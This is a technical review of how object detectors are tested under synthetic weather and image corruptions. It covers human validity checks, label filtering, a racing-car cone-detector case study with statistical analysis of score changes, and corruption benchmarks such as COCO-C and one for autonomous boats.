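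The experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show how often objects change. They tested a network that steers a car, for which the lane matters more than a complete list of vehicles, and measured how well inconsistent outputs predicted crashes. On the snow images, the method predicted 141 of 196 crashes. Testing a detector requires checking every labelled box in the generated image. A second detector could do this with little effort but not reliably, because it may also miss a cyclist in the snow, leaving it unclear whether the cyclist is still in the image.

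## Human judgement of whether an altered image is still a fair test

An image with synthetic fog added keeps the labels of the original image. If the fog completely hides a traffic cone, no detector could find it, but the evaluation program still counts a miss. An alteration can invalidate a label either by making the object unrecognisable, as dense fog does, or by turning it into something else, as a generative model does when it changes a cyclist into a bush.

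Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels that the program under test uses. They distinguish validity from realism. Automold draws fog as white circles, which may look nothing like fog even when every car behind them is easy to recognise. A generated street scene can also look natural after losing a cyclist who was in the original image. A fair test needs a valid image whose original label is still right. Realism matters separately, for whether the result carries over to real weather.

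### Checks of generated images by people

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check images from five test generators. They studied only classification, in which a network names the one thing an image shows without drawing boxes. The images were handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. Each generator started from images of a single class, the digit 5 or a pizza, and searched for changes that made a network misclassify them. Two people then classified each image or marked it as showing none of the task's classes, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images if the two disagreed about their validity.

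The house numbers gave the worst results:

| Generator | How it changes the image | Valid images | Valid images with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | brightens, darkens or adds patches | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | adds faint noise | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | uses a generative model | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | uses a generative model | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | redraws the outline of the digit | 61% | 9% |

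Sinvad produced 100 images of house numbers that the network supposedly misclassified. Two assessors agreed on 74 of them and judged 67 valid, but at most about six of those 67 still showed a 5. For most of the other valid images, the network's change from "5" to another label may have been correct.

A search for failures tends to collect spoiled images, because removing the 5 from an image easily stops a network from classifying it as a 5. A weather test that applies the same fog to every seed image doesn't select images this way, so it probably spoils a smaller share of labels. Image size also matters. The house-number images are only 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a distant pedestrian in a road photograph. At least 83% of the valid ImageNet images, which are larger, kept their label with every generator.

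DeepXplore's "light" operator is the closest of these to a weather operator. It adds or subtracts the same amount at every pixel, and it turned some images almost entirely white or black. Riccio and Tonella suggest limiting the total difference between seed and mutant. Some of the tools limited only the size of each step, and many small steps can still add up to a blank image.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two programs that assess validity automatically by checking whether an image resembles the network's training data. The programs agreed with people 78% of the time overall, but on DeepXplore's handwritten digits, one of them accepted all 18 images that people had rejected and rejected 65 of the 75 that people could read. The training digits all have a black background, so the program treats a grey background as abnormal even when the digit is legible. A similar program trained on clear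 road photographs might well reject fog images that make good tests.

### How much change people tolerate

People can check a few hundred images one by one, but a test with many thousands needs a general limit on how far an operator may go. A limit on the operator's own setting works poorly, since the same increase in brightness reveals objects in a dark photograph and washes them out in a bright one. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, therefore set the limit on the change in the image. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives the alteration:

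visual change = 1 − VIF

The result ranges from 0, when nothing is lost, to 1, when everything is lost. Hu and colleagues also set it to 0 when the alteration is invisible or improves the image.

Hu and colleagues then measured how much visual change people tolerate. About 2,000 participants saw ImageNet photographs for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a noise pattern, and answered "car" or "not car". The experiment covered eight alterations, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs for each. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each alteration, the researchers looked for the amount of visual change at which participants' accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

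For frost, the accuracy limit was a visual change of 0.84, and people gave the same answer as on the original photograph up to 0.91. The accuracy limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.77 for contrast and only 0.48 for random colour changes. On the tiny photographs in another dataset, CIFAR-10, the frost limit fell to 0.61, so a limit measured on one kind of image may be far too high for another.

A limit of 0.84 means that the statistical test found no clear drop in accuracy up to that point, though some people may still have failed to recognise some cars. With more answers, the same test could detect a smaller drop, which would lower the limit.

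Hu and colleagues turn these limits into two requirements. Within the range of alterations that people tolerate, a network's accuracy should be no lower than on the original photographs, and its answers should stay as consistent as they are under the slightest alterations. The consistency requirement is a metamorphic relation whose valid range is measured on people, and it can be checked without labels. In 2022, none of 13 networks met the requirements with 95% confidence. Many shortfalls were small, partly because telling cars from other things is easy. ResNet50, a standard network, fell from 99.6% to 99.1% under frost. On the CIFAR-10 images, one network lost eight percentage points when the contrast changed.

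In a larger experiment, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*) tested 7,718 people on 14 alterations, again with 200 milliseconds per image but with 16 classes to choose from. As the alterations grew stronger, people's accuracy declined slowly at first and then rapidly beyond a turning point. This makes a threshold workable, because the images that are hard to judge lie in a fairly narrow range. None of the 21 networks tested matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur.

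Five types of blur affected people in nearly the same way, so a tester could apply the measurements for one to the others. Motion blur affected people differently and needs its own limit. Neither experiment included fog, rain or drops on the lens, so frost is the closest they come to a limit for weather. VIF suits alterations that weaken local detail or add noise, as fog roughly does, but not a raindrop that shifts part of the scene to another place in the image.

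### From whole photographs to single objects

Both experiments covered only classification, and a single limit for the whole image is not enough for detection. Fog reduces contrast more for distant objects, so a near car may be obvious and a far one invisible in the same photograph. Participants in a classification experiment also know that there is one thing to name, whereas a detector has to determine whether anything is there.

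Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the method to detectors by splitting detection into finding an object and naming it. They had people do each part under a time limit. According to *Human Experiment*, a page of supplementary material, the experiments covered artificial frost and changes in brightness. The split rests on a simple product:

precision of detection = precision of finding × precision of naming what was found

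If 90% of a detector's boxes lie on real objects and it names 80% of those objects correctly, 72% of its detections are correct. A detector that meets the human standard for both finding and naming objects also meets it for detection as a whole, but it can meet the overall standard while failing one of the two. For example, if frost lowers the share of boxes on real objects to 85% while the share named correctly happens to rise to 90%, the share of correct detections rises to 76.5%, even though more of the boxes are false.

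The two parts can also reveal differences that average precision (AP) does not show. When detecting people in the PASCAL VOC photographs, two detectors had the same AP of 0.39, but one scored 0.77 for meeting the finding requirement and 0.84 for naming, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The formula above concerns precision, which does not count missed objects, so a fog test also needs to compare recall.

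The difference between finding an object and naming it also matters when people check labels carried over from the original image. An annotator who sees the old boxes drawn on the foggy image knows where to look, and may accept a faint smudge as a pedestrian that nobody would have noticed unprompted. An annotator who has just seen the clear photograph has the same advantage. To measure what a person could find, the tester has to show the altered image first and without boxes.

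A model could do some of this checking. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tried this for image search, not detection. They had LLaVA, a model that can answer questions about pictures, rate altered images on nine criteria of realism. Using a model is much cheaper than hiring people, but a high realism rating doesn't show that a particular pedestrian is still recognisable.

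### What label filtering does to the score

Label filtering removes the labels of objects that a person can no longer recognise in the altered image. The testers of the autonomous racing car described in the next section did this by hand. Suppose a photograph contains ten cones, fog hides three of them, and the detector finds six of the other seven. Its recall is 6/10 = 60% with all ten labels and 6/7 ≈ 86% after filtering.

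Sometimes a detector finds an object that people cannot see. If one of the six detections is a hidden cone, the filtered recall is only 5/7 = 71%. If the tester has deleted that cone's label, the program also counts the correct detection as a false alarm. Marking hidden cones as objects to ignore is better, because detecting them then does not affect the score. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) has a similar rule for a different kind of test, which inserts an extra object into a photograph and compares all detections except that of the inserted object.

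Filtering can also make a detector appear to improve as conditions get worse. In this invented example, every cone the detector finds is one that a person can see:

| Fog | Cones a person can see | Cones found | Recall, all labels | Recall, filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| Moderate | 7 | 6 | 60% | 86% |
| Dense | 3 | 3 | 30% | 100% |

In dense fog, only the nearest cones keep their labels, and those are the easiest to detect. The filtered scores for the three conditions therefore come from three different sets of cones. To isolate the effect of the fog, the tester has to score the clear image on the same reduced set. Filtering can also remove a whole class from mAP: if the only motorcycle in the test set disappears in the fog, the filtered mAP is an average over the remaining classes. Tests that compare a detector with its own output on the seed image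 need filtering too, because otherwise the detector would have to report cones that the fog has erased.

A safety argument needs both the filtered and the unfiltered recall. In moderate fog, the detector misses four cones, but the filtered recall of 86% counts only the one that a person could have seen. Better training might fix that miss, and the filtered recall is the fairer measure of whether it has. The other three misses are just as dangerous to the vehicle, and only the unfiltered recall includes them.

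### Human sight as the standard

The case for using people as the standard is that these systems take over tasks people now do. A car that overlooks a pedestrian any driver would have seen is hard to defend. In an earlier position paper, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues present human performance as a way to specify part of the minimum a vision system should achieve. They give an example of a failure that a human tester would hardly think to look for. They added noise to a street photograph at a level that an image-quality formula rated as invisible to people. The detector YOLOv4 then reported a sign as a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the original. The example used a single image, and no participants confirmed that the noise was invisible.

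Image noise also affects people and networks differently. In the 2024 experiment, Gaussian noise and uniform noise affected people in much the same way, but most networks handled uniform noise better. Under very heavy Gaussian noise, with a visual change above 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate than people. Filtering test images by human judgement would discard the images on which such a network outperforms people. A tester needs those images to find out whether a detector works better than a driver's eyes in the dark.

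A detector that finds objects people cannot see in synthetic fog may not find them in real fog. Adding synthetic fog reduces the photograph's noise along with its contrast, so the detector may be able to amplify differences too faint for a person to see. In real fog, camera noise would hide those differences.

The experiments also gave people less information than a driver has. A driver watches for longer than 200 milliseconds and can notice a grey patch because it moves against the background. Hu and colleagues left time-related hazards out of their 2022 study because altering a single image cannot represent them. Limits measured with briefly shown still images are suitable for comparing a person with a detector that also works on single frames. But they probably understate what a driver would see, so a tester who uses them to filter labels may excuse a detector for missing objects that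 a driver would have seen.

Some objects will be invisible to both the driver and the detector. A careful driver slows down in these conditions, which a comparison of eyesight alone doesn't take into account. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 43 m to stop from 20 m/s and about 13 m from 10 m/s. If the three hidden cones are 25 m away, the faster car will hit them unless another sensor detects them. The slower car can still stop if the cones become visible at 15 m and the detector detects them at that distance. For a safety argument, the most useful version of unfiltered recall therefore counts every object within the stopping distance, whether or not a person could have seen it.

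## A case study of one detector: accuracy by condition on an autonomous racing car

Oxford Brookes University's racing team builds a driverless car for Formula SAE, an international engineering competition. Yellow cones mark one edge of the course, blue cones mark the other, and orange cones mark places such as the start line and the stopping area. The car's detector has to find each cone and identify its colour. If it misses one, the car may lose time, hit the cone and take a penalty, or leave the course and fail the event. In *A Scenario-Based Functional Testing Approach to Improving DNN Performance* (2023), Zhu, Tran and colleagues describe how they tested this detector in seven synthetic conditions, retrained it and tested it again.

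The detector is YOLOv5s, the small version of a YOLO model from 2020. It came pretrained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the racing team trained it further on 644 photographs of cones. Only a few of these showed blur, darkness or strong light. The test set has 100 photographs of a course the team set up on campus, with 520 cones in total.

On these photographs the detector had 93.01% precision, 92.12% recall and 90.13% mAP@50. The precision and recall are consistent with 479 cones found, 41 missed and 36 false alarms, since 479/515 is 93.01% and 479/520 is 92.12%.

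### From a suspicion to a retrained detector

A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software edits the code. Nobody can repair a neural network by editing its weights by hand, so its developers have to train it on more data, and the few images on which it failed are rarely enough. Zhu and colleagues therefore look for a whole condition in which the detector does badly, because an operator can then produce plenty of training images for it. Their method repeats four steps:

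1. The tester looks through the images on which the detector failed and guesses what they have in common. This gives a suspected weak scenario.
2. The tester builds a separate test set for that scenario and scores the detector on it, to confirm or reject the suspicion.
3. If the scenario is weak, the developer continues training the existing network on images of it, mixed with a sample of the original training images. The sample is there to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at what it could do before.
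4. The tester scores the new network on the treated scenario and on all the others. Any remaining failures start the next round.

Scenario tests of road vehicles usually check whether a system meets requirements set in advance. This method is exploratory because the tester doesn't know at the start which conditions will matter.

Zhu and colleagues found that many of the detector's errors on the 100 test photographs were in pictures with poor light or bad weather. They chose seven conditions to test: bright light, darkness, flare, rain, fog, water on the lens, and speed, meaning motion blur from a fast car.

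### Seven conditions from the same 100 photographs

Zhu and colleagues adapted their operators from Automold. They set brightness to 0.9, darkness to 0.4 and fog to 0.4, but give no strength for flare, rain or speed. Their water operator blurs the image and overlays a layer of drops.

Equal settings do not make the conditions equally hard. In Automold's original code, a darkness of 0.4 leaves 60% of each pixel's lightness, which corresponds to about a third of the light and is far from night. A brightness of 0.9 multiplies the lightness by 1.9, so every pixel with a lightness above about 134 out of 255 turns white. This probably matters more for cones than it would for cars, because the cone classes differ by colour, which is lost where pixels turn white. The team's adapted versions of the code may behave somewhat differently.

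Each operator produced one mutant from each seed image, 700 in all. The testers then manually removed the label of every cone they could no longer recognise. They do not report how many labels they removed in each condition. Apart from the removed labels, all seven conditions contain the same cones in the same places.

None of the mutants combines two conditions. Applying every ordered pair of different operators would add 4,200 images, with more than 20,000 labels to check by hand. Checking the labels probably limits this kind of test more than generating the images, which a computer can do in minutes.

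### Scores on the mutants, before and after retraining

On the 700 mutants, the detector's precision was 92.41%, its recall 91.36% and its mAP@50 87.91%. Precision and recall each fell by less than one point, but mAP fell by 2.2 points, possibly because the detector gave some correct boxes lower confidence scores. That can lower mAP even if the detector still finds the same cones.

An average drop of 2.2 points could mean that accuracy fell by 2.2 points in every condition, or that it fell by 15.5 points in one and did not change in the other six. A developer who saw only the average would not know which images to collect.

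It also helps to report precision and recall separately for each condition. In *AegisBench*, water glare raised the false alarms of one detector, Faster R-CNN, from 33 to 655 and lowered its precision from 0.967 to 0.513, while its recall fell only moderately. On a racetrack, a detector that reports cones where there are none needs different training images from one that misses real cones.

Zhu and colleagues did score each condition separately, but they set no threshold for calling a condition weak, and they went on to treat all seven together. They picked 10% of the training photographs at random, about 64, and applied the operators to them. They added another random 10% without changes and continued training the existing network on the mixture. They then ran this weather-trained detector on the same mutants:

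| Condition | Change in mAP@50, in points | Same share of 520 cones |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | +6.74 | +35 |
| Fog | +1.97 | +10 |
| Rain | +1.86 | +10 |
| Flare | +1.39 | +7 |
| Dark | +0.63 | +3 |
| Water | −0.28 | −1 |
| Speed | −1.01 | −5 |

The right-hand column only gives a sense of scale, because mAP is not a count of cones. The overall gain of 1.6 points is the unweighted mean of the seven changes. Bright light accounts for 60% of it, and the other six conditions gained 0.76 points on average.

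### The shortage of orange cones

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know why speed and water had not improved. They looked through the remaining failures and noticed that the detector did worse on orange cones than on the others. Separate scores for each colour confirmed this, with an average precision of 50.05% for orange. The training set had hardly any orange cones:

| | Yellow | Blue | Orange | Total |
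|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cones | 2,324 | 2,349 | 65 | 4,738 |
| Test cones | 77 | 347 | 96 | 520 |

Orange cones make up 1.4% of the training cones and 18% of the test cones. The weather retraining may have made this imbalance worse, because a random tenth of the training photographs contains, on average, six or seven of the 65 orange cones. The orange cones probably stand in groups, which makes it more likely that a random tenth would miss them all. If all 65 were in ten photographs, that would happen about a third of the time.

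To produce more orange cones, Zhu and colleagues wrote an operator that turns the blue pixels inside a blue cone's box orange. Unlike the weather operators, it also requires changing the label, from blue to orange. They trained five more detectors, each starting from the weather-trained one. Each was trained on 10% of the original images plus a set of recoloured images, which ranged from 10% to 50% of the size of the original training set. The best result came at 30%, where the average precision for orange reached 65.84%.

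That is a gain of 15.8 points on a weakness much larger than any effect of weather in the study. Most of the original detector's errors may have involved orange cones, but it missed fewer than half of those cones on the seed images, since half would be 48 and it missed only 41 cones of all colours. Scoring the detector by cone colour at the start might have been more useful than adding weather.

### Whether orange cones explain speed and water

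The detector was weak on orange cones, but that does not explain why its accuracy fell only on the speed and water sets. All seven sets of mutants show the same 96 orange cones, apart from any whose labels the testers removed, so the weakness should lower accuracy in every set. Accuracy improved on the fog, rain and flare sets.

The explanation could still hold if blur had made orange cones in particular harder to find after the retraining, since the speed and water operators both blur the image. But Automold's rain function also blurs the image, and the score in rain rose by 1.86 points. Checking this would require orange scores in each condition from before and after the weather retraining, and the study gives scores by colour and condition only for the weather-trained detector.

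It also does not report whether accuracy in the speed and water conditions recovered once the detector was trained on more orange cones. Zhu and colleagues give scores for the five new detectors, and for one trained on real photographs, by colour over all 800 images, not by condition. They write that performance on the other scenarios stayed at the same level, which would mean no recovery for speed and water if those are among the scenarios they meant.

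Even a recovery would not have proved much, because an improvement in a weak class raises mAP in every condition. In this invented example, extra training on orange cones adds 16 points to the orange score and changes nothing else:

| Average precision, % | Clear, before | Fog, before | Clear, after | Fog, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 96 | 93 | 96 | 93 |
| Yellow | 96 | 93 | 96 | 93 |
| Orange | 50 | 47 | 66 | 63 |
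| mAP | 80.7 | 77.7 | 86.0 | 83.0 |

The mAP in fog rises by 5.3 points, but the detector has not become more robust to fog, because fog still lowers the score by 3 points in every class, as before. To measure robustness, a tester has to subtract the change on clear images from the change in fog. Zhu and colleagues do not report the weather-trained detector's score on the seed images alone, so some of its 1.6-point gain may be a general improvement unrelated to weather.

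The mix of classes can also make a detector look weak in a scenario where it isn't. Suppose a detector finds 96% of blue and yellow cones and 60% of orange ones, in any weather. The team takes its clear photographs around the whole course, where 10% of the cones are orange, and its rainy ones near the start line, where 40% are. Recall is then 92.4% on the clear photographs and 81.6% on the rainy ones, so rain appears to lower recall by about 11 points although it has no effect. Making all mutants from the same seed images prevents this error, unless the label filtering removes more cones of one colour than of another.

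The usual mAP is less exposed to this problem because it weights all classes equally, but the racing-car study appears to have calculated its mAP differently. With equal weights, 50.05% for orange would limit the mAP to 83.35% even if blue and yellow were perfect, but the weather-trained detector scored about 89.5% on the mutants. Zhu and colleagues define their mAP as an average "over all images", which suggests that they ranked the detections of all colours in one list. The precision and recall on the seeds are also consistent with a count over all 520 cones.

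A pooled score of this kind gives the orange class about 18% of the weight, while the usual mAP gives it a third. A gain of 15.8 points on orange would therefore raise the pooled score by about 3 points and the usual mAP by about 5. The study's scores are comparable with each other but probably not with mAP figures from elsewhere.

### How large a change has to be

Chance is a simpler explanation for the falls in speed and water. If each of the 520 cones is an independent trial with a 92% chance of success, the standard error of the recall is

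√(0.92 × 0.08 / 520) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% range is about ±2.3 points. Another 100 photographs of the same kind could easily have given a recall of 90% or 94%. Cones in one photograph share the same light and background, so they are not really independent, and the true range is wider. With 5.2 cones per photograph and a correlation of 0.2 between them, which is an invented value, it would be ±3.2 points. No such short formula exists for mAP, but it is unlikely to be much steadier than recall.

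A comparison between two detectors on the same photographs is more precise than this, because a difficult photograph tends to lower both scores. Suppose that each score has a standard error of 1.2 points and that the two have a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference is then

√(1.2² + 1.2² − 2 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.2) = 0.54 points

and the 95% range is about ±1.1 points. Without the correlation it would be ±3.3. This is why two separate error ranges can overlap even though the difference between the scores is significant, as *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) points out about its own plots.

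If recall falls by one point, the detector has lost about five more cones than it has gained. If it lost 20 and gained 15, the difference is well within chance. Even if it lost five and gained none, the evidence would be weak, because five coin tosses all land on the same side about once in 16 attempts. This test set is therefore too small to give strong evidence of a one-point change in recall.

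A paired bootstrap gives the range for mAP directly. For the speed condition, it would work like this:

1. Save the labels of the 100 speed mutants and the boxes that both detectors return on them.
2. Draw 100 seed images at random with replacement, so that some appear two or three times and others not at all.
3. Compute each detector's mAP on the speed mutants of the drawn images, and subtract one from the other.
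4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If this range excludes zero, the change is unlikely to be due to the choice of photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) used the same kind of resampling to put a range around each entrant's average precision in object detection. *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (2025), which compares programs that plan chemical syntheses, used the paired version with 10,000 draws and the same test for zero. The percentile method in step 4 is one of several ways to turn the draws into a range. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that another, the "basic" bootstrap, almost always does worse at covering the true value.

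Each draw has to take a whole photograph, because cones in the same photograph tend to be detected or missed together, and a false alarm belongs to a photograph but not to any labelled cone. For the overall score, all seven mutants of a drawn photograph have to be included together. The 700 mutants have up to 3,640 labels, and a tester who treated these as independent would get a range of only ±0.9 points for recall. That range is too narrow, because the mutants still show the same 100 scenes.

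The same draws could also test whether speed responded differently from the other six conditions. The program would subtract the average change for those six from the change for speed, then check whether the range of the result excludes zero. Testing all seven conditions separately raises the risk of a false positive. If the conditions were independent and none had changed, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one 95% range excluded zero.

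By these rough figures, the gain of 6.74 points in bright light is almost certainly more than chance. The fall of 0.28 points in water is indistinguishable from no change, and the fall of 1.01 points in speed is borderline at best. The gains of one to two points in fog, rain and flare might be real, but checking this would require the saved detections. The improvement on orange cones is convincing even with only 96 of them, since it corresponds to about 15 cones.

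A bootstrap over test photographs does not measure the variation that comes from training. Zhu and colleagues drew their training samples at random and report one result for each version of the detector. A different tenth of the photographs would have produced a different network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a fog test of a drone detector, addresses part of this problem by training the main model three times and reporting the mean and standard deviation. Without such repeats, both the best result at 30% recoloured images and the small fall in speed could be due to chance.

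### What the retraining gains are worth

The training and test mutants were made from different photographs but with the same operators, so the network could have learned the peculiarities of Automold's code, such as the way it bleaches colours. The gain in bright light shows that the detector can learn to handle this operator, but not whether it would also do better when the sun overexposes a camera.

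*DeepTest* (2017) had the same limitation. It retrained a network that steers a car on the original training data plus two thirds of a set of synthetic fog and rain images. The network's mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in synthetic fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in synthetic rain, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original images. The small improvement on the original images suggests that most of the gain was specific to the synthetic weather and did not come from more training in general. A stricter control would retrain a second copy for equally long on unaltered photographs.

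Reusing one test set is also a problem. Zhu and colleagues found the orange weakness by examining failures on the test photographs, then used the same photographs and their mutants to score five treatments and choose the best. The best of five similar detectors usually owes part of its lead to luck. A new set of photographs, kept aside until the end, would give a fairer estimate than the reported 65.84%.

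The same problem affects Zhu and colleagues' comparison with real photographs. They trained another detector on 10% of the original training images plus 145 new pictures of orange cones taken by another team. The detector trained with 30% recoloured images beat it. From this and the earlier results, they conclude that synthetic training images can be as good as natural ones.

But 30% of the training set is about 193 images, a third more than the 145 new photographs. The training photographs have 3.6 blue cones each on average, so recolouring all the blue cones in 193 of them would create about 700 orange cones. The study does not give the number of orange cones in the new photographs. It also tried five different amounts of recoloured images but only one amount of real photographs. A fair comparison would use the same number of orange cones and the same number of attempts for both kinds of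 image. The experiment does show that recolouring helped, and it took very little effort.

An earlier study from the same university suggests that the synthetic conditions were mild. In *Vision in adverse weather*, Teeti, Muşat and colleagues (2022) trained YOLOv5s on sunny photographs from a racing car and tested it on real photographs. Its mAP@50 was 0.95 in sunshine, 0.53 with real drops on the lens and 0.22 after sunset. The detector only had to find blue and yellow cones, so a shortage of orange cones cannot explain the lower scores.

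The drop of 73 points after sunset is far larger than any in the synthetic test. The average loss over that test's seven conditions was 2.2 points, so darkness can have caused a drop of at most about 15.5, unless the detector did better in some other condition than on the seeds. The two studies used different photographs, and some of the droplets in the 2022 set hid cones completely, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, results at a darkness setting of 0.4 are evidently a poor guide to performance when racing after sunset. The 2023 study used only one setting for each condition, so it could not determine how much darkness the detector would tolerate. Pettersen and Zhu later tested this on the same team's detectors by raising the severity step by step.

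## Benchmarks that apply corruptions at fixed levels

Zhu and colleagues tested one detector at one setting per condition. A benchmark fixes a list of operators, called corruptions in this literature, and several severity levels for each, so anyone can run the same test on another detector. Every detector gets the same scenes with the same fog, so differences in fog cannot explain differences in score.

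### The 2019 benchmark

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, altered the test images of three labelled collections. PASCAL VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes contains street scenes. The altered versions are PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. The corruptions come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classification by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. There are 15 of them, in four groups:

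- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 main corruptions has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered copies of every test image. The benchmark does not include rain, darkness or flare. Splashes on the lens appear only among four extra corruptions, which developers may use while they are still adjusting a detector. The main 15 are for the final test, and the rules forbid training on them because the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector handles corruptions it has never seen. The racing-car study instead used the same operators for training and testing.

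Michaelis and colleagues published the code as a Python library, imagecorruptions. Many of the original functions expected square colour images of a fixed size. The library accepts colour and greyscale images of any size and no longer needs a separate program for motion blur.

The benchmark has two measures. If P(c, s) is the detector's score under corruption c at level s, the mean performance under corruption is

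mPC = (1/15) × Σ over corruptions [ (1/5) × Σ over levels P(c, s) ]

and the relative performance under corruption is

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

P is the average precision at an IoU of 0.5 on PASCAL and the stricter mAP@50:95 on the other two datasets. Both the corrupted and the clean score are measured against human labels, so rPC differs from the relative mAP in NRTK's tutorial, which compares a detector with its own earlier output.

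The main results are for Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015 that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Michaelis and colleagues trained it in three ways:

| Test set | Ordinary images: clean → corrupted (rPC) | Stylised images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C | 80.5 → 48.6 (60.4%) | 68.0 → 50.0 (73.5%) | 80.4 → 56.2 (69.9%) |
| COCO-C | 36.3 → 18.2 (50.2%) | 21.5 → 14.1 (65.6%) | 34.6 → 20.4 (58.9%) |
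| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 → 12.2 (33.4%) | 28.5 → 14.7 (51.5%) | 36.3 → 17.2 (47.4%) |

With ordinary training, the detector kept 60% of its clean-image score on PASCAL-C but only a third on Cityscapes-C. Michaelis and colleagues cite the many small objects in Cityscapes as a reason for the larger drop. Cityscapes also uses a stricter score than PASCAL, which probably accounts for some of the difference between them. It doesn't explain the difference from COCO, which uses the same score as Cityscapes.

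A program stylises a training photograph by repainting it with the textures of a randomly chosen painting. The layout stays the same, so the original bounding boxes still apply. A car might take on the brushwork of a seascape, so the network has to rely more on its shape. Training on stylised and ordinary images together raised mPC by 16% on PASCAL-C, 12% on COCO-C and 41% on Cityscapes-C, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. None of the 15 corruptions was in the training data, so the detector cannot have gained by learning quirks of the code that generates them. Michaelis and colleagues found smaller gains on photographs of real rain, snow and night.

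### Where the two measures disagree

On COCO-C, the detector trained only on stylised images has the highest rPC of the three and the lowest mPC. It keeps two thirds of its score under corruption, but it had far less to lose. The disagreement is easiest to see with invented scores, each an average over five levels:

| Detector | Clean | Fog | Rain | Motion blur | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
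| A | 60 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 60% |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 75% |
| C | 60 | 52 | 50 | 6 | 36 | 60% |

B has the better ratio, but A is more accurate in every condition, so a buyer choosing between them should take A. The ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a change in training made the detector more robust or just better in general. Even then, the ratio can rise while the drop in accuracy stays about the same. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a larger backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, its clean score on COCO rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its mPC from 18.2 to 23.4. The ratio, rPC, rose from 50.2% to 56.6%, although corruption still lowered the detector's score by about 18 points. They rank detectors by mPC and ask for the clean score, mPC and rPC.

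A and C have the same mPC and the same rPC, but C detects almost nothing in motion blur. A developer would find this weakness only in the separate scores. Averaging over levels hides failures in the same way. A detector that scores 50 at the first three levels and 0 at the last two has the same mean as one that scores 30 throughout. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* therefore reports the mean and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores across severities divided by their mean. Detectors trained only on clean images had a lower mean in fog and a higher coefficient of variation.

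### Thirteen detectors for autonomous boats

Something close to the case of A and C occurs in a benchmark for boats that steer themselves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, a paper that first appeared online in July 2025, added ten corruptions to the 15 of 2019. Four are single effects:

- rain streaks, from 2,000 to 4,500 of them;
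- drops on the lens or window, from 60 to 300, with light rays bent by the water;
- sun glare, whose radius grows with the level;
- a square that covers part of an object or its surroundings.

Another five corruptions are fixed pairs of effects, such as rain with fog, and the last applies two randomly chosen effects to each image. Drops that appear at a low level stay in the same place at higher levels, so a detector doesn't do worse at level 4 just because a drop landed on a different ship. The glare is always centred on the top edge of an object's bounding box, whereas Automold puts its flare at a random point, often in empty sky.

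Wang and colleagues tested 13 detectors from four families on the SeaShips collection, and trained each one five times on clean images. The score for each corruption is the share of the clean mAP@50 that the detector keeps, averaged over the five levels. Averaged over all 25 corruptions, this is the same measure as rPC. Two of the detectors came out equal. One is YOLOv8l, and the other is RT-DETR-R50, a transformer, which is a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other:

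| Share of clean mAP@50 kept, % | YOLOv8l | RT-DETR-R50 |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 65.6 | 93.8 |
| Low contrast with drops | 51.9 | 67.9 |
| Fog | 97.7 | 99.4 |
| Drops on the lens | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Frost | 68.1 | 63.7 |
| Rain | 90.1 | 75.5 |
| Snow | 74.1 | 58.4 |
| Average of all 25 | 84.7 | 84.6 |

The averages varied by a little over one point between training runs, so 84.7 and 84.6 are a tie. The gaps of 28 points in low contrast and 15 points in rain and snow are far larger than this variation. An operator in a rainy northern port would therefore want a different detector from one who mainly sails under flat grey light.

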